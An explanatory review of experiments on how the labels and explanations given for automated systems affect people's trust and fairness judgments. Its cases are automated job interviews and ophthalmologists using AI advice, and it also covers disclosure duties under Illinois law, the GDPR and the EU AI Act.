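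In the first experiment, 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, each rated one of ten terms without any description of the system. The choice of term accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 36 per cent in how tangible it seemed and 18 per cent in how competent it seemed. "Computer" scored highest on competence, at 4.23 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for "artificial intelligence" and 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model".

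The same people then compared the system with a human on 13 tasks. Their ratings did not differ significantly by term but varied widely by task. On a scale where 3 means "as good as a human", they rated the system at about 3.8 for predicting the weather and about 2 for evaluating job interviews. Only diagnosing mental illness scored lower. People therefore start with little confidence in automated interviews, the subject of the group's earlier work.

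The second experiment used two scenarios from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a system evaluates a customer service employee by analysing recorded calls. In the other, it assigns a factory worker to check a machine component. Each of the 622 participants read one scenario, in which the decision-maker was either a manager or a system with one of six names. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

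| Decision-maker | Fairness, evaluating | Trust, evaluating | Fairness, assigning | Trust, assigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
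| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

For evaluating an employee, participants rated a system called a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.05 points higher on fairness (d of about 0.7) and 1.19 points higher on trust (d of about 1.0) than one called "artificial intelligence". Changing the name closed more than a third of the fairness gap between AI and the manager, and more than half of the trust gap. But participants still rated every system as less fair and less trustworthy than the manager for this task, and the task affected ratings more than any name did.

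Langer and colleagues write that "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" led to better ratings than "artificial intelligence" overall, but their regression does not support a claim about all tasks. Its coefficients for the names apply only to evaluating employees, because it includes interactions between name and task and uses evaluation as the reference task. For assigning work, "sophisticated statistical model" had the lowest averages on both ratings.

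They also conclude that the choice of words can determine whether a study replicates. Lee had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm that assigned work. The new experiment also found none when the system was called a "computer program" or a "robot", but participants trusted it significantly less than the manager when it had any of the other four names. One of those names was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so terminology cannot explain why the closest repetition of Lee's comparison gave a different result. Names do seem to matter for this task, since the gap of 0.68 points between "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model" is too large to attribute easily to chance. Smaller gaps are less informative because each group had only about 45 people.

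The names had no significant effect on procedural justice, which the researchers measured with seven questions instead of one. They suggest that opposite effects on individual questions may have averaged out. Their participants had only a few sentences of information, and the researchers expect names to matter less when people have specific information, such as how accurate the system was in testing.

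In research on explanations, a higher fairness rating is not evidence of better understanding. An employer could win some trust by calling its AI a statistical model without telling employees anything more about how it evaluates them.

### Doctors who use AI advice

Higher trust is not necessarily an improvement for professionals. Langer and colleagues had noted in the stakeholder model that users can trust a system too little or too much, and a convincing explanation can lead them to trust it too much. Langer's University of Freiburg profile lists a 2024 paper with Baum and Schlicker that applies signal detection theory to human oversight, treating oversight as the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory distinguishes between the ability to tell good advice from bad and a general readiness to accept advice.

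A made-up example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an AI system gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor who rejects its advice always chooses the opposite. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 75 per cent of the right advice and 50 per cent of the wrong advice:

0.75 × 80 + 0.50 × 20 = 70 correct decisions

With explanations, the doctor accepts more of everything, 90 per cent of the right advice and 75 per cent of the wrong:

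0.90 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 77 correct decisions

Accuracy has improved, but the doctor now catches five of the system's errors instead of ten. The usual measure of how well someone tells right advice from wrong, d′, falls slightly, from 0.67 to 0.61. Accuracy rose only because the doctor is more willing to agree with a system that is usually right. A study that measured only accuracy, or only how much doctors liked the explanations, would not show this.

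In April 2026, the journal *Human Factors* published a study by Hunsicker, Schulz, Leist, Kiefer, Boden, Rothaus, König and Langer on how explanations from an AI system affect ophthalmologists when they diagnose and treat patients. The study covered efficiency, diagnostic accuracy, the doctors' perceptions and how well the system fits into their workflow. Langer's profile gives the title as *Explanations as time-efficiency pitfalls in AI-assisted clinical decision-making*, while a listing of the journal's contents has *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026). Both titles emphasize the time that explanations can take. Hunsicker and Leist had already worked with ophthalmologists on a user study of decision support, which Leist, Profitlich and colleagues (2025) published as *Towards Trustable Intelligent Clinical Decision Support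 Systems*.

A loss of time would fit the stakeholder model, in which expert users who want to get a task done may reject a system because of unnecessary information. But explanations do not always slow doctors down. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, by other researchers, reports a test in which six ophthalmologists examined images of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They worked without AI, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and an explanation. The prediction improved accuracy, and the explanation added little overall. For mild disease, however, accuracy improved significantly only with the explanation. The doctors were significantly faster with explanations than in either other condition.

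Differences in the work may account for some of this contrast. Screening means checking one image for one disease, and an explanation that highlights a suspicious spot could shorten the search. In a full consultation, where the doctor also has to choose a treatment, an explanation may add to what the doctor has to read.

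## Tests by other researchers and the duty to inform, 2019 to 2026

The Saarland experiments suggested that applicants react worse when told what an automated interview analyses than when told why it is used. The experiments were too small to show whether giving reasons is better than saying nothing. Other research groups have since tested both kinds of explanation, as well as explanations for rejections.

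### Reasons and the employer's appeal

In *Fair and Flexible?!*, Basch and Melchers (2019) asked 203 German-speaking working people to imagine an invitation to a recorded video interview, in which applicants answer preset questions by webcam and the company evaluates the recordings later. They randomly varied whether the invitation explained that the format is standardized, that it is flexible, both or neither. According to the standardization text, all applicants get the same questions and the same amount of time, and the company judges them by the same criteria, so appearance, sympathy and chance matter less.

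This text raised fairness ratings by about half a point on a five-point scale (d = 0.55). Participants also thought the interview offered a somewhat better chance to show their abilities (d = 0.32). The flexibility text made the interview seem easier to use (d = 0.41) but not fairer. These results are better evidence than "Spare Me the Details" that giving reasons can improve reactions compared with saying nothing. However, people evaluated these interviews, so the result may not apply when AI does.

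The standardization text changed three ratings of the employer's appeal by 0.16, 0.08 and 0.00 points, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. As in the 2018 experiment, the mediation analysis split these totals into positive indirect effects (0.16 to 0.27) and negative direct effects (−0.11 to −0.16), though the direct effects were not significant. This invitation contained no technical details that could have intimidated anyone, so the similar pattern strengthens the suspicion that the negative direct effect in 2018 came partly from the method.

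### Descriptions of what the evaluator considers

Participants had more at stake in one of the five studies in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020). The 213 undergraduates believed that they would soon record a five-minute interview and that the best performers would go on a list for future job opportunities. The researchers told some that an algorithm would evaluate the recording and others that human resources professionals would. Half of each group also read that the evaluator would consider the content of their answers and their facial expressions, posture and tone of voice. Participants rated the procedure after preparing for eight minutes, and the researchers then dismissed them without recording anything.

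The description made human evaluation seem fairer (d = 0.46) but did not do the same for the algorithm. Langer and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such descriptions can harm fairness ratings, but Newman and colleagues report no significant fall. The size of the change for the algorithm follows roughly from their statistics. Measured in standard errors, the effect for human evaluators was 2.33. The test of whether the two effects differ gave 2.41, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.4 standard errors if the groups were of equal size:

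2.33 − 2.41 × √2 ≈ −1.1

This fall of about 0.2 standard deviations could easily be chance. It is in the same direction as the result in "Spare Me the Details" but weaker.

Newman and colleagues also offer a different explanation, that people may doubt an algorithm can make good use of expressions and tone even when it has them. When they asked participants whether the evaluation would put a person's answers in context, the description improved ratings for human evaluators but not for the algorithm. If this explanation is right, leaving out the details would not address the doubt, and the employer would have to show that the algorithm uses the information well.

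Reactions may also depend on which features a description names. In another of their studies, 1,654 employees of a large private university read about a new procedure for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. They rated its fairness at 3.58 out of 7 when the description named leadership skills, attitudes and potential for growth, and at 3.30 when it named profitability, hours worked and project completion (d = 0.18). The gap was similar whether an algorithm or a team made the decisions. "Spare Me the Details" used only one set of features, mainly facial expressions, gestures and voice, so its readers may have objected more to those features than to being told about them.

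### Explaining a rejection

In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine that a company had rejected them for a job as senior marketing manager. In the scenario, the selection process had been unpleasant, with interview questions that felt too personal. Either a human recruiter or an AI conversational agent had interviewed them and selected the candidates for the next round. Half of the participants received no reason for the rejection. The others read that the top candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and had worked in senior management and in the industry.

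The table shows how much the explanation raised average ratings, with Cohen's d calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Rating | Gain when AI decided | Gain when a person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 0.32 (d = 0.45) | 0.05 (d = 0.08) |
| Fairness of the process | 0.40 (d = 0.37) | 0.20 (d = 0.22) |
| Interpersonal treatment | 0.52 (d = 0.53) | 0.20 (d = 0.22) |
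| Intention to recommend the company | 0.37 (d = 0.33) | 0.19 (d = 0.18) |

The explanation raised ratings of outcome fairness and interpersonal treatment significantly more for the AI than for the recruiter. An AI with an explanation was rated about the same as a recruiter who gave none, or slightly better.

In the vacation experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, explanations had helped only when they came from a person. The contrast may be partly due to sample size, since Malin's groups, with about 230 people each, were more than six times as large. The two studies also used different measures and situations. But Malin's results fit poorly with the idea that people don't expect reasons from software, since the AI that gave no reason received the lowest rating on all four measures.

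The explanation cited ordinary qualifications that most people would accept as relevant to a senior job, but did not mention what the AI had analysed. The experiment therefore supports giving reasons for a rejection, but it can't show whether employers should tell applicants what the AI analysed.

### Why surveys look more favourable to transparency

Two surveys from 2026 seem to contradict the finding that descriptions can do harm. Yu and Kim (2026), in *Perceived AI interview design and organizational attractiveness*, showed 755 job seekers a scenario with screenshots of an AI interview. Those who found its decisions more transparent also found the employer more attractive (r = 0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Shen and Gao (2026), in *When algorithms evaluate people*, also report a positive correlation between perceived transparency and attractiveness among 520 Chinese university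 students.

All of Yu and Kim's participants saw the same scenario, yet their transparency ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. The variation must come from differences between the participants, for example in their attitude to AI or how generously they answer questionnaires. Such differences would affect many ratings at once, and all seven ratings in this survey, including how well people thought they understood AI, correlated positively with one another.

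An experiment, unlike a survey, can test how opinions change when an employer changes what it tells people. Suppose a description lowered every applicant's opinion of the employer by 0.3 points. Applicants who found the procedure clearest would still like the employer most, and the correlation between clarity and opinion would stay the same, because subtracting a constant from every rating does not alter it. A survey could therefore find a strong positive correlation even where the description lowers opinions of the employer.

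It is also possible that feeling well informed does make people like an employer more. Employers could use this only if they knew how to make people feel informed, and in "Spare Me the Details" participants rated the letter with the most information as the least transparent.

### What people ask when they can choose

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let people ask for the information they wanted, whereas the experiments tested information that researchers had selected. They interviewed 24 people recruited from a job agency and from an apartment complex where mostly retirees lived. Each participant had to decide whether an institution should adopt an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for the care of older people. Participants could question a researcher in two 15-minute phases and had a list of sample questions in the second.

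People who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it operates. This partly supports the advice to explain why, since many applicants would probably consider an automated job interview risky. However, questions about intentions cover more than the justifications in the experiments did. Someone who asks why a company uses software may want to know whether it is saving money, and a letter about personality and job fit would not answer that.

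The explanations made participants more confident in their decisions, but Schmude and colleagues also observed that participants had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how much they had understood. Some tried to rely on others to understand it for them. Confidence is therefore not a reliable measure of comprehension.

### What employers have to tell applicants

The law limits employers' freedom to choose whatever information produces the best ratings. Langer and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organizations to inform people about automated decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 added further duties. The table lists the main ones.

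| Law | What applicants must learn | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act, in force since January 2020 | Before a recorded interview: that AI may analyse it, how the AI works and which general types of characteristics it uses. The employer also needs the applicant's consent. | Process information |
| GDPR, applicable since May 2018 | The purpose of using their data. If software alone makes a decision with significant effects, also meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. | Process information and a stated purpose |
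| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software | That the employer is using such a system on them. After a decision that seriously affects them, they can ask for the system's role and the main elements of the decision. | Notice of use, then an explanation of the decision |

The Illinois act most clearly requires the kind of description that lowered ratings in "Spare Me the Details". The GDPR requires something similar for fully automated decisions and gives applicants the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. None of the three laws expressly requires an employer to show applicants evidence that the analysis predicts job performance.

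The Illinois act and the GDPR apply in December 2026. The AI Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its rules on hiring systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. Employers need to check whether that postponement is in force.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. An automated interviewer that recognizes nervousness from an applicant's face, like the one in the Saarland video, would therefore probably be illegal in the EU today, even if its use were better explained to applicants.

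### Whether to withhold information

Based on their results, Langer and colleagues advise employers who describe an automated interview to add reasons for using it, such as its benefits for applicants, its relevance to the job and its validity (how well it identifies suitable people). They also raise the "potentially controversial" possibility of limiting information in some domains.

But they also argue that saying nothing may damage an employer's public image more than an honest description that makes some applicants uneasy, and that openness may benefit the employer in the long run. Companies may neglect long-term effects, though, so lawmakers might have to require disclosure even when it does not serve a company's short-term interests.

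That reply is stronger than the case for withholding. The experiments measured opinions minutes after reading, before an applicant could find out what the company had left out, so they could not detect the harm such a discovery might do. "Spare Me the Details" also did not show that a description with reasons makes an employer less attractive than a bare invitation does, so there is no proof that complying with the law makes an employer less attractive.

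### Is acceptance the right goal?

The dispute rests on the assumption that higher ratings are better. They usually are for the employer, but applicants also need to judge whether to take part. An applicant who withdraws over privacy worries after learning that software will analyse their voice may have made a sound decision based on true information. On the privacy questionnaire, those worries count as a worse reaction whether they are justified or come from a misunderstanding.

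A justification can also persuade when it is false. Participants in "Spare Me the Details" could not check the claim that the program could infer personality traits. If technical detail gives readers something to doubt, as Langer and colleagues suggest, a vague assurance will get better ratings partly because it gives them less to doubt.

As with doctors who receive AI advice, a better measure than average acceptance would be whether people can tell good from bad. In a made-up example, researchers describe two interview systems, one that predicts job performance well and one that does not. After reading a general assurance, 80 per cent of people accept each system. After reading a notice that includes the evidence, 75 per cent accept the good system and 40 per cent accept the poor one. Average acceptance is higher with the assurance, at 80 per cent compared with 57.5 per cent, but only the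 notice with evidence helps people tell the systems apart.

Acceptance still matters, because applicants and employers both lose if unfamiliar wording frightens people away from a fair and useful interview. Feeling that an interview is creepy is also not the same as assessing the evidence. Researchers should measure acceptance alongside understanding, and treat a rise in acceptance as an improvement only when the system is good enough to justify it.

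### A notice and a way to test it

The following notice is for an imaginary company that hires telephone support staff. All its figures are invented.

> We will ask you to record answers to four questions. Software will score a written transcript of your answers, and a recruiter will use the scores to help decide whom to invite. The software does not analyse your face or the sound of your voice. It scores whether your answer solves the customer's problem, which is the main task in the job, and whether you explain the steps in a clear order, because customers have to follow your instructions by phone. Among 400 people we hired earlier, those with higher scores for solving the problem tended to get better ratings from their supervisors a year later (correlation 0.30), but there were many exceptions. The connection with later ratings was weaker for explaining the steps clearly (correlation 0.15),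 so this counts for only a fifth of the score. If you object to the software, you can write to us before the interview or up to 14 days after it. A recruiter will then assess your recording without the score, and your objection will not count against you. If we reject you, you can use the same address to ask for the main reasons and to challenge the decision.

The notice gives a reason and evidence for each feature. An employer that wanted to add pitch of voice would have to provide both, and should drop the feature if it had no evidence. The notice does not replace the fuller privacy information that the GDPR requires, such as how long the company keeps the recording.

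Researchers could test the notice by randomly assigning volunteers to read one of three versions, with at least 100 people per version. One group would read the full notice, and another would read it without the sentences about evidence. The third would read a version that gives both correlations as 0.02, meaning the scores predict almost nothing. Actual applicants should not receive this version, because it describes a worse system than the real one.

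Questions that test comprehension should have correct answers. Researchers could ask participants whether smiling would raise their score, whether long pauses would lower it, how well the score predicts supervisors' ratings, and how to get an assessment without the software. They should also ask participants how sure they are of each answer, to identify those who are confident but wrong.

A separate set of questions would cover fairness, unease, privacy concerns, the employer's appeal and willingness to take the interview. Half the participants should answer these first, in case the comprehension questions raise doubts. The researchers should report the two sets separately, because a combined score could hide that people misunderstand a notice they like.

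The comparison between strong and weak evidence is the most informative part. If people understand the figures, they should be less willing to accept the interview when the correlations are 0.02. If acceptance is equally high in both groups, the approval the notice produces does not depend on whether the software works.
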